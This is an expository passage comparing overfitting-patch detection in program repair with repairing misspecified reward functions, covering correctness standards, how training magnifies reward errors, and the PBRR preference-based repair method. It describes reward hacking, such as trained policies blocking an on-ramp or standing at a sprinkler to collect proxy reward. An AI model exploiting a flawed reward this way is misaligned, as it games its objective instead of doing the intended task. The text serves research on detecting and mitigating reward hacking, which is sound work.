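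**Forbidden edits.** Anti-patterns are types of edits that a repair tool should not make, such as deleting a control statement or adding an early exit. They target the deletions that made up most of GenProg's plausible patches, on the assumption that correct fixes rarely take that form. Of Xiong and colleagues' 139 patches, anti-patterns rejected 27 wrong ones and one correct one. PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of the 27, so the two checks could be useful together. But deleting code is the right fix for some bugs, as Kali's correct patches showed.

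**Learned classifiers.** A classifier can also learn from labelled examples what correct patches look like. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes ODS, a classifier that uses 202 features of a patch and the code around it, such as whether the patch uses a local variable or moves existing code. ODS never runs the program, which made it 138 times faster than PATCH-SIM. It is based on the hypothesis that some features indicate correctness in any project and for any repair tool. On a dataset of 10,302 patches, ODS detected 70.0% of the overfitting patches, and 94.7% of the patches it rejected were in fact overfitting.

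More recent classifiers use neural networks. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang et al., 2026) first trains a language model to give similar representations to pieces of code that do the same thing but are written differently. Its classifier reached 88.35% accuracy on 2,274 patches. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) compared 15 ways of representing code and got the best accuracy, about 84%, from graphs that include the program's data and control flow. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the patches are correct, because if 96% are wrong, a classifier that rejects every patch is 96% accurate.

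### How the checks did on new patches

Most of these methods were developed on patches from repair tools that stop at the first patch to pass the tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, tested the methods on patches from PraPR, a tool fast enough to try every edit in its search space. They ran PraPR on 796 bugs in Java programs and got 1,988 patches that passed the tests. At least two people compared each patch with the developers' fix, and they labelled only 83 correct.

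The table gives the results for methods that need no gold patch. Its last two columns show the share of patches that were correct before and after filtering. The denominators differ because PATCH-SIM could not run on every program, the ODS figures cover only the older half of the bugs, and Yang and colleagues excluded patches that had been in the embedding classifier's training data.

| Method | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches kept | Correct before | Correct after |
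|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-patterns | 361 of 1,905 | 55 of 83 | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Similarity to the original code (S3) | 1,826 of 1,905 | 4 of 83 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Opad, tests from EvoSuite | 267 of 1,905 | 81 of 83 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Opad, tests from Randoop | 346 of 1,905 | 68 of 83 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| PATCH-SIM | 210 of 493 | 7 of 10 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| ODS | 1,034 of 1,263 | 14 of 46 | 3.5% | 5.8% |
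| Embedding classifier | 1,220 of 1,653 | 53 of 76 | 4.4% | 10.9% |

Correct patches made up a smaller share of the total after filtering with anti-patterns than before. ODS rejected most of the wrong patches, but also most of the correct ones and more than 40% of the developers' own fixes. The embedding classifier, which turns code into lists of numbers and learns from them, did best, but about nine in ten of the patches it kept were wrong.

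Yang and colleagues traced many of the errors to the methods' assumptions. PATCH-SIM rejected a correct patch that changed "greater than or equal to zero" to "greater than zero", because some passing tests no longer entered the block after that condition and their traces changed a lot. Opad rejected a correct patch that removed a check for missing data, because a test generated from the faulty program relied on that check.

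Engineers who use similarity scores assume that a correct patch stays close to the original code. This held for 902 patches from 21 older tools, but for the newer tool PraPR, two of the three measures showed no reliable difference between correct and wrong patches. The scores also depend on how an edit is written. Changing an "if" condition to "false" has the same effect as deleting the whole block, but by one measure the first edit is 6 away from the original code and the second is 51 away.

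ODS had trouble because PraPR changes only one line at a time, often replacing a function call with another of the same type. Most of the 202 features do not capture such a change. For one bug in the charting library, ODS accepted 23 of PraPR's 103 patches, and only two of those were correct.

Ranking patches by how predictable their code was to a language model worked better than ranking them by similarity. Bugs with both correct and wrong patches had 9.6 patches on average. Ranking by predictability put the first correct patch at position 4.1 on average, while the best similarity measure put it at 6.3. A random order would put it at about 5.3 if each bug had one correct patch, and earlier if some had more, so the similarity rankings did worse than a random order.

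### What a filter leaves for the developer

Even a much better filter would struggle with so few correct patches. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the correct patches and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. From Yang and colleagues' 1,988 patches, it keeps about 75 of the 83 correct ones and lets through 381 of the 1,905 wrong ones:

share correct = 75 / (75 + 381) ≈ 16%.

About five in six of the remaining patches are still wrong. For half of them to be correct, the filter would have to reject 96% of the wrong patches while keeping 90% of the correct ones.

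Developers do not want to read many patches. In a survey reported in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), 72% of participants preferred to review no more than five. If the patches in the example were all for one bug, five drawn at random would include a correct one 19% of the time before filtering and 59% after. Filtering helps, but it still leaves a 41% chance that all five are wrong.

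The share of correct patches after filtering depends heavily on the share before it. Of the 902 patches from older tools, 248 were correct, and 63% of those left by the same hypothetical filter would be correct. A filter can therefore look reliable on the patches its developers collected, yet pass mostly wrong patches from a tool that searches more widely.

Counting patches can also obscure how many bugs are repaired. If a filter rejects the only correct patch for a bug, the repair is lost, while rejecting a wrong patch makes no difference if a correct one already ranks above it. Wu and colleagues report an evaluation of patch filters by the developers of one of them, PRISM, who ran ten repair tools and counted how often the top-ranked patch for a bug was correct. Without a filter, this happened 176 times. PATCH-SIM reduced the count to 127. PRISM brought modest gains, raising the count to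 185 and reducing the number of patches a developer would have to inspect before reaching a correct one from 609 to 537 across all the tools.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, argue that a filter should at least beat picking patches at random. If a bug has N patches, K of them correct, and a developer reads n at random, the chance of finding at least one correct patch is

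P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n patches from N. With five patches, two of them correct, reading two gives a 70% chance and reading three gives 90%.

Williams and colleagues tested six patch-checking tools on patches from repair tools that had all run under the same conditions and time limit. The six included methods that run the program, methods that only inspect the code, and learned classifiers. Random selection did better than the tool in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the tool.

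One reason is that there may be few patches to filter. In an earlier experiment they cite, ten repair tools ran for three hours, and when a tool found any patches for a bug, it found a median of two different ones. If one of the two is correct, a perfect filter saves the developer from reading at most one patch.

Language models can produce far more candidates. *Decided or Open* (Nafis, 2026) analyses an archive of 55,466 candidate patches for 488 bugs, or about 114 per bug. On that archive, a learned selector chose correct patches more often than every simpler method tested. On two other benchmarks, it did worse than choosing the patch that the models had generated most often.

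### What the stronger checks need

Generated tests caught 72% of wrong patches and Invalidator caught 79%. Both rejected few correct patches, but both required the developers' fix. Wu and colleagues recommend describing such results as audits of past repairs, because nobody fixing an open bug could have obtained them. A written specification can replace the developers' fix. Wu and colleagues describe a study of small programs with contracts, which state what each function must do. A tool could search for inputs on which a patch broke the contract. Most large programs have no such contracts.

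Nafis explains that running more tests can show that a patch is wrong but can never confirm that it is correct. Suppose two repair tools are tied except for one unreviewed patch each, for different bugs. If testing shows that both patches are wrong, the tools remain tied. If testing finds no fault in one of them, that patch may still be wrong, so tests alone can never establish that either tool is better. Someone has to confirm a patch by reviewing it or by proving that it is equivalent to the developers' fix.

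Even a gold patch, the developers' own fix, is useful only if the tests run properly. Language models sometimes reproduce that fix exactly, and those copies should pass. For bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model trained for program repair, had reproduced the fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. In one comparison, rerunning the developers' fix resolved in 0.8 hours what 34.7 hours of extra testing had not.

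An open bug has no developer fix to rerun, so maintainers have to rely on contracts, tests written from the requirements, or their own review.

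## What makes a reward patch correct, and why feedback does not settle it

A reward function has no gold patch, so we need to define "correct" before we can ask how often patches are correct. There are several possible definitions, and a patch can meet one but fail a stricter one. A small invented example with a known true reward shows how the definitions differ.

### Five actions and three patches

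An agent chooses once among five actions. Two of them, D and E, are nearly worthless, but the proxy scores them highest. The only feedback is a person's judgment that B is better than D.

A policy trained on the proxy takes D, which scores 20, while B scores 6. To fit the feedback, a correction has to put D below B, and subtracting 15 from D does that. The correction might apply to D alone, to a feature that D and E share, or to a feature that A, D and E share.

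| Action | True reward | Proxy | −15 from D | −15 from D and E | −15 from A, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Action with the highest reward** | A | D | E | A | B |
| **True reward of that action** | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Correcting D alone is an incomplete fix. The policy moves to E, which has the same fault, and the true reward rises only from 0 to 1. Correcting both D and E leads the policy to A, the best action. Patching A as well causes a regression, because the proxy reward for A was already correct. The patch makes it wrong, and the policy chooses B instead.

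The three patches fit the feedback on this comparison equally well by any measure. Each leaves B at 6 and D at 5, so under the Bradley–Terry model each predicts that a person will prefer B to D with probability 0.73.

### Four standards of correctness

Under the strictest standard, the patched reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. The two rewards can still differ, because some changes to a reward never affect the ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such changes. They include doubling every reward and potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′.

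Suppose Φ is 10 at a checkpoint in a racing game and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The agent gains 9 when it arrives at the checkpoint and loses 10 when it leaves. With discounting, one visit adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so circling through the checkpoint earns nothing extra. With a plain bonus for arriving and no penalty for leaving, the agent could collect extra reward by circling.

A patch can put the five actions in the right order and still fail this standard, because a policy can also choose among actions at random. Suppose a patch scored A at 10, B at 9, C at 2, E at 1 and D at 0. Always taking B would then score 9, while taking A 80% of the time and D 20% of the time would score 8 on average. Under the true reward, the first policy earns 6 and the second averages 8.

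A weaker standard requires only that the patched reward and the true reward have the same optimal policy. The patch to D and E passes, although it still scores D above C. This standard suits a designer who can train to the optimum. Real training often stops short, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent.

Unhackability is a third standard. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, not counting ties. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding 1 for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable over the eight possible sets of rooms. However, the robot can still get the highest proxy score while leaving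 the kitchen dirty, so an unhackable reward need not have the right optimal policy. The patch to D and E has the right optimal policy but is hackable.

When policies can randomize freely, unhackability is as strict as the first standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

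They proved that a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition to the theorem: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. They do lie on a line if, for example, three policies choose between actions A and B, with one never taking A, one taking it half the time and one always taking it. Any reward that distinguishes A from B ranks these policies in one order or its exact reverse, so two such rewards cannot partly agree on the ranking.

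Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. Scoring D above C does no harm if training never leads to either. One remedy they suggest is to ignore pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by less than some threshold. If differences of up to 2 do not count, the patch to D and E meets the relaxed definition on the five actions. The patch to D alone still fails, because it scores E above A, and their true rewards differ by 9.

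The most lenient of the four standards compares the trained policy with a reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a proxy earns less true reward than the reference. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes the reference as the behaviour a designer had in mind while writing the reward or, if the reward was learned, the behaviour that supplied the data. If the reference always takes C, the patch to A, D and E passes, even though it ruined the reward for the best action.

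| Standard | −15 from D | −15 from D and E | −15 from A, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks all policies correctly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unhackable over the five actions | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Same optimal policy | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| No worse than always taking C | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The last row depends on the choice of reference. If the reference were a policy that always takes D, all three patches would pass. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose using the value attained if nobody deploys an agent, which does not depend on any earlier policy. They object to measuring failure by distance from the optimum, because a policy can fall far short of the optimum and still do good.

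To grade the harm below that threshold, they add a second reference value, the value of a world that develops independently of human preferences. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and the independent world is worth 0, an agent that lowers the value to 90 has destroyed a tenth of the value people had, and one that lowers it to 10 has destroyed nine-tenths.

### Why wrong patches should be common

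The argument that many plausible reward patches will be wrong has four premises:

1. Feedback covers few of the behaviours that a policy could produce.
2. Many different corrections fit the feedback.
3. The learning algorithm has no reliable bias towards the right correction.
4. Training on the patched reward pushes the policy towards the errors that remain.

The first three premises have close parallels in program repair, where test suites are small, plausible patches outnumber correct ones, and a tool usually returns the first patch that passes. The fourth is the main difference between the two fields. Each premise faces a serious objection.

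### How little the feedback covers

An agent that chooses among five actions at each of 100 steps can produce about 10⁷⁰ action sequences. Working at the pace of the contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues, a person could make at most about 6,000 comparisons in five hours.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the number of possible behaviours is the wrong thing to count, because a proxy can produce a very bad policy and still need correcting on only a few transitions, and designers can aim their comparisons at those. The five-action example supports them, since two well-chosen comparisons would settle the matter. Comparing B with E would rule out the patch to D alone, and comparing A with B would rule out the patch to A, D and E.

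The difficulty is knowing which questions to ask. An incomplete fix tends to show up in the next round of training. If the designers patch D alone and train again, the policy takes E, somebody notices, and the next round of feedback covers it. A regression is harder to find because it can keep the policy from taking the action that would expose it. After the patch to A, D and E, the policy takes B, a respectable action, and avoids A because A now scores −5. Nobody sees A unless the reference policy happens to take it.

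### How many corrections fit

In the example, a correction that subtracts 15 from a set of actions puts D below B only if the set includes D and leaves out B. The set may also include any combination of A, C and E, so eight such corrections fit the feedback. Four of them leave E at 15, and the policy takes E. Two lower both E and A, and the policy takes B. Only the other two, which lower E but not A, lead the policy to take A.

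A correction of this kind is less likely to be right when there are more hidden faults. If k unflagged actions all score above the best one, the correction has to lower all k scores without lowering the best action's. One in 2ᵏ⁺¹ corrections does this, or one in 2,048 for ten hidden faults. These odds assume that all the corrections are equally likely, and a learner that exploits shared features could do much better or much worse.

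Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a correction can also satisfy a preference by raising the reward of the preferred behaviour. Instead of lowering D, a patch could add 15 to B. That puts B at 21, just above D, so the policy takes B.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards consistent with the feedback. Here it contains every reward that scores B at least as high as D. Each new comparison can remove some of these rewards. The question is whether enough comparisons would leave only the true reward, or at least only rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

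The best objection to this premise comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, who worked out what unlimited feedback leaves undetermined. Suppose people compare every possible pair of trajectory fragments, again and again, and make mistakes at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Their answers then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If people compare only complete trajectories from the starting states, their answers leave undetermined some potential shaping and the rewards of transitions that no policy can reach. Neither affects which policy is optimal, so most of the ambiguity is harmless for a designer who only wants the optimal policy in the same environment.

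People who never make mistakes supply less information about how much better one option is than another. Suppose an agent can take B for certain or accept a gamble with equal chances of A, worth 10, and C, worth 2. The gamble is worth 6 on average, so the agent should accept it only if B is worth less than 6. Error-free comparisons show only that A beats B and B beats C, so B could be worth 3 or 9. The frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap between two options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse option 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 2% of the time when they differ by 4.

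These theorems limit the premise but do not refute it. They assume infinite data and an accurate model of human error, but a reward patch is usually based on a small batch of answers from people whose errors follow no known formula. Too many corrections fit the data because the data are finite. More data would help, but the theorems do not show how much is enough.

### What the learning algorithm adds

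When several corrections fit the feedback, the learning algorithm's bias determines which one results. An algorithm that changes as few actions as possible would patch only D, which is the incomplete fix.

Most learners work with features, and the result can then depend on which features the designers supply. Suppose the correction is a weighted sum of three features: one that only D has, one that D and E share, and one that A, D and E share. All the weights start at zero. D has all three features and B has none, so each step of gradient descent on the comparison changes the three weights by the same amount. By the time D has lost 15, each weight is −5. A has lost 5 and E has lost 10, which gives

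A = 5, B = 6, C = 2, D = 5, E = 5.

The policy takes B. If the designers had left out the third feature, the two remaining weights would each reach −7.5, E would fall to 7.5, A would stay at 10, and the policy would take A. The feedback and the algorithm are the same in both cases, but the extra feature turns a correct patch into a regression. The designers cannot tell from the comparison of B with D whether that feature belongs in the model.

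The bias matters even more if the agent later works in a different environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that if the agent can reach very different states there, the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's bias. Smaller changes in the environment can also expose errors in the reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the designers learn the reward from an expert's demonstrations. The expert's choices depend only on the average reward of the two states, so the learner could add 10 to the first state's reward and subtract 10 from the second's without contradicting the data. In an environment where the action always leads to the first state, the reward would be wrong by 10.

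A bias can also help, as Prophet's learned preference for patches that resemble human fixes did in program repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a bias into their reward learner so that it tends to lower the reward for rejected behaviour and leave the reward for preferred behaviour unchanged. In the example, this bias discourages adding 15 to B, but it does not distinguish between the three patches in the table, since none of them changes B.

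A designer could also decline to choose a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli say that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss instead. If the three patched rewards in the table were the only candidates, an action's loss under each would be the gap between its reward and the highest reward available.

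| Action | Loss if D alone is patched | Loss if D and E are patched | Loss if A, D and E are patched | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 0 | **9** |
| C | 13 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Among single actions, the method picks B, which avoids the nearly worthless E but gives up the best action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by requiring a policy to do well across a set of plausible rewards. The protection covers only rewards in the set. If designers make the set wide enough to be safe, the worst case may rule out every ambitious policy.

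### How training magnifies small errors

Suppose a patched reward is very accurate on average over the data used to fit it. Let d(x) be the frequency of behaviour x in those data, π(x) its frequency under the trained policy, and e(x) the size of the reward's error on x. If the data include everything the policy does, then

average error under the policy = Σ π(x) e(x) = Σ [π(x) / d(x)] d(x) e(x) ≤ (largest ratio π/d) × (average error on the data).

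If the reward is off by 10 on an action that occurs once in every 1,000 actions in the data, that action adds 0.01 to the average error on the data. A trained policy that always takes the action takes it 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the data, and the average error becomes 10. In software, this ratio stays near 1 when users choose inputs much as the testers did, but training a policy on a reward that overestimates an action raises the ratio for that action.

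In tasks with many steps, the ratio can grow quickly even if the policy changes little at each step. Suppose an agent reaches some state only by making the same choice ten times in a row. If the policy that produced the data makes that choice half the time, it reaches the state about once in 1,000 attempts. A new policy that makes the choice 90% of the time reaches it in about 35% of attempts. The new policy is only 1.8 times as likely to make the choice at each step, but it is about 357 times as likely to reach the state.

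Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that low error on the data cannot guarantee a good result. They study a language model that generates responses and a reward model that scores them. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's usual responses. Let C be the average, over the responses of some better policy, of how many times more often that policy gives a response than the language model does. For any method of choosing a response, there are cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least

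¼ √(C ε²).

With an error of 10 on one response in 1,000, ε² is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. If the better policy always gives a response that the language model gives one time in 1,000, C is 1,000. The square root is then 10, and the guaranteed shortfall is 2.5. The bound applies to every method because a rare response with a high score may be excellent or overrated, and a method falls short in one of those cases whether or not it trusts the score.

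More optimization makes a method more likely to find the overrated response. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. If one response in 1,000 is bad but outscores all the others, the chance of returning it is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100, 63% for N = 1,000 and 99% for N = 5,000. Huang and colleagues observed the same pattern on a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with N and then fell as the scores kept rising.

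*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models worked poorly for training, and tended to cause reward hacking, when they accurately ranked responses from an existing dataset but were less accurate on responses from the model being trained.

### When the remaining errors do little harm

Designers can respond by limiting how far the policy moves. *Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee in terms of r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy,

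true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The term χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. If r is 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 1.8 and a χ² of 4 has a guaranteed true gain of (1.8 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. At the same r, a policy that always takes an action the reference policy takes one time in 1,000 has a χ² of 999. The subtracted term is then about 19, so even a proxy gain of 15 does not guarantee any true gain.

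The researchers tested this by training policies on faulty proxies with and without a penalty on χ². The table shows median true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
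| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in all five tasks, and adding the penalty made it do better than the reference in all five. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, as judged by the true reward, which a designer would not have. The benefit also varied, and in the pandemic task the penalized policy barely improved on the reference, while training on the true reward did far better. Because the penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference, it keeps the policy from reaching distant improvements as well as distant errors.

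A different objection is that training may never reach many of the errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy-gradient training, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, each action has a score that determines its probability, and that score changes at the rate

probability of the action × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

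The probability of a rare action therefore rises slowly, even if its reward is large. Suppose designers patch only D, and the starting policy takes A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20%, D 9.9% and E 0.1%. The average patched reward is 6.71. At first, the score for A grows at 0.4 × 3.29 = 1.32, and the score for E at 0.001 × 8.29 = 0.008. Because A's score grows about 160 times as fast as E's, the incomplete fix looks correct.

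Some errors even help training. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can stall for an arbitrarily long time around a mediocre action it already takes often. If the starting policy nearly always took B, a patch that scored B too low could help it reach A sooner. So whether an error matters depends on the starting policy and the training method as well as the reward.

This is a strong objection to any claim that training will find every error, but it holds only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues guarantee that errors on rare outputs make little difference if those outputs start out rare enough, and the required rarity grows exponentially with training time. In their model, with feature vectors of length 1, each extra unit of training time makes the requirement about 22,000 times stricter. The bound is conservative, so real training may tolerate errors on less rare outputs. But when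 only D is patched, E still scores 5 more than A, so a designer who stops training early and sees the policy take A has not learned what a longer run would do.

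## Learning a correction from preferences

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, chooses among corrections that fit the same human judgments. To do so, it uses a rule for selecting which behaviours people compare and a loss function that favours some corrections over others.

### One round of repair

PBRR adds a correction g to the proxy reward. It alternates between training a policy on the corrected reward and refitting g to preferences between that policy's runs and a reference policy's. Each round, it records k runs of each policy and collects a preference for each of the k² pairs with one run from each policy. It then fits a new g from scratch to the preferences from all rounds so far.

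In the traffic task, the first policy trains on the original proxy and learns to block the on-ramp, while the reference policy drives roughly as people do. The answers favour the reference policy, which contradicts the proxy, so the new g has to change the ranking. If the next policy exploits another error, the next round compares that behaviour with the reference too. A program repair tool usually works from a fixed test suite, but here each round creates new tests from the current policy's behaviour.

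The number of answers overstates how much behaviour they cover. With k = 19, a round produces 361 answers about only 38 runs.

### The loss function

Before fitting g, PBRR splits the answers into two groups. One contains the pairs that the original proxy ranked as the person did, and the other contains the pairs it ranked the opposite way. The loss is

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻,

where

- L_pref = −Σ log P(preferred run beats the other), summed over all pairs, with P from the Bradley–Terry model and the patched reward;
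- L⁺ = the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly;
- L⁻ = the average of g(preferred run)² over pairs that it ranked wrongly.

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two runs in a pair, and g(τ) is the total discounted correction over a run.

L_pref makes the patch fit the feedback, just as program repair requires a patch to make the failing test pass. In the earlier five-action example, subtracting 15 from D and adding 15 to B both put B ahead of D by 1, so L_pref is 0.31 in both cases.

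L⁻ penalizes only one of these two patches. Because B is the preferred action, adding 15 to its reward incurs a penalty of 15² = 225 before weighting, while subtracting 15 from D's reward incurs none. This biases the method towards lowering proxy rewards that are too high.

L⁺ guards against regressions. Suppose the person also prefers A to B, which the proxy scores at 10 and 6. L_pref for this pair is already only 0.018, but the fit can reduce it further by widening the gap, for example by raising A to 16. That change isn't needed to match any human answer, and L⁺ adds a penalty of 6² = 36 for it. L⁺ protects only runs that somebody has compared. It also penalizes only changes to a run's total, so a correction can raise one step and lower another without penalty if the changes cancel out.

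The two penalties weaken as repair proceeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, which grows with each round. If the penalties discourage a needed correction, enough answers can eventually override them.

Preferring to lower rewards resembles the approach of Kali, a program repair tool that could only remove functionality and mostly produced wrong patches. The bias is better justified for reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high somewhere. In those cases, removing the unintended incentive is the right repair, whereas Kali often removed features that users needed.

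### Results on four tasks

The researchers used four simulated tasks in which training on the proxy produces clearly bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few drives by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so strict rules stay in place when infections are low | Imitates measures that governments took | 6,241 |
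| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a few demonstrations by a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays the agent for standing at a sprinkler, where dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program answered all the questions in place of a person. It calculated the return of each run under the true reward and drew an answer at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The runs were complete episodes, except in the insulin task, where the researchers cut each episode of 5,760 steps into three parts to save memory.

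They compared PBRR with several alternatives. One trains on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as in *Correlated Proxies*. Another learns a whole reward from preferences without using the proxy. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction to a written reward, as PBRR does, but fits it with L_pref alone and uses no reference policy. They also tested the last two methods with the penalty added, and used the true reward to choose the best form of penalty, an advantage no real designer would have.

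After two updates to the reward, PBRR scored well above every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, it matched the method that learns a reward from scratch. By the end of the experiments, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each. The performance of several alternatives fluctuated as more preferences were collected, so a designer without access to the true reward could not tell which round to stop at.

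The original experiments used three random seeds. The researchers later ran six more, with fewer rounds in every task except the tomato task, and averaged the middle five of the nine results. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of feedback.

Replacing the full loss with L_pref alone made PBRR less stable and lowered its average score in all four tasks. The researchers also trained the residual method with the full loss, but it still needed more answers than PBRR in every task except traffic. The loss and the comparisons with the reference policy therefore both contributed to PBRR's performance.

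### Two ways to fail at watering tomatoes

The tomato task is small enough to show why. An agent moves around a grid and earns true reward the first time it visits each tomato. The proxy rewards the same visits but also rewards standing at the sprinkler, so the correct patch only has to remove the sprinkler's reward.

The residual method never found that patch. Its first policy walked to the sprinkler and stayed there, passing three tomatoes on the way. Both runs in every comparison came from this policy, and the simulated judge preferred whichever run had visited more of the three. The correction therefore raised the reward around those tomatoes, which increased the next policy's incentive to go there. Each round repeated the process, and the agent never explored the tomatoes in the top half of the grid. Because both runs in every comparison had the same fault, the judge's answers contained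 almost no evidence that the sprinkler was the problem.

PBRR with L_pref alone failed differently. Its reference policy visits three tomatoes in another part of the grid, and the judge usually preferred those runs to ones that stood at the sprinkler. The fault did show in the judge's preferences this time, but fitting them raised the reward of everything the reference policy did. The trained policy then copied the reference policy and ignored the tomatoes on the right-hand side. With all three terms, the fit lowers the sprinkler's reward instead, so unexplored tomatoes keep their proxy reward.

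Learning a reward function from scratch led to another failure. After 1,800 answers, the learned function rewarded the agent every time it entered a square with a tomato, so the agent kept revisiting one tomato. The proxy already rewarded only first visits, so PBRR did not have to learn that rule.

### When one comparison is enough

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two minimal examples in which an agent chooses once among four actions and the reference policy always takes action 3. The numbers below are invented, but they preserve the order of events in both examples.

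| Action | True reward, example 1 | Proxy, example 1 | True reward, example 2 | Proxy, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 (reference) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In the first example, the policy takes action 1, which has the highest proxy reward. A person prefers action 3 to action 1, so the correction lowers the reward for action 1 below 5 and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The next policy takes action 4, which is the best. One comparison was enough because the proxy ranked the other three actions correctly.

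The researchers extend this example to n actions and compare PBRR with a method that picks two actions at random for each question. Only a question that includes action 1 can expose the fault. A random pair includes it with probability 2/n, so the random method needs n/2 questions on average. With 1,000 actions, that would be 500 questions, while PBRR needs one. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and this one suits PBRR because the proxy's second choice is the right action.

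The second example begins the same way. After the first correction, the policy takes action 4, and a person prefers it to action 3 because it is worth 6 rather than 5. The proxy also ranked action 4 higher, so L⁺ discourages any change and the repair stops without trying action 2, which is worth 9. The repair can therefore stop too early even when the proxy's only errors are overestimates, as they are here, because any action that beats the reference policy can be treated as correct.

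This example assumes that people never make mistakes. If they instead chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they would pick action 4 over action 3 only 73% of the time, while the proxy's scores predict more than 99%. The difference would show that the proxy overrates action 4, and the fit could lower its score once the penalties had faded enough.

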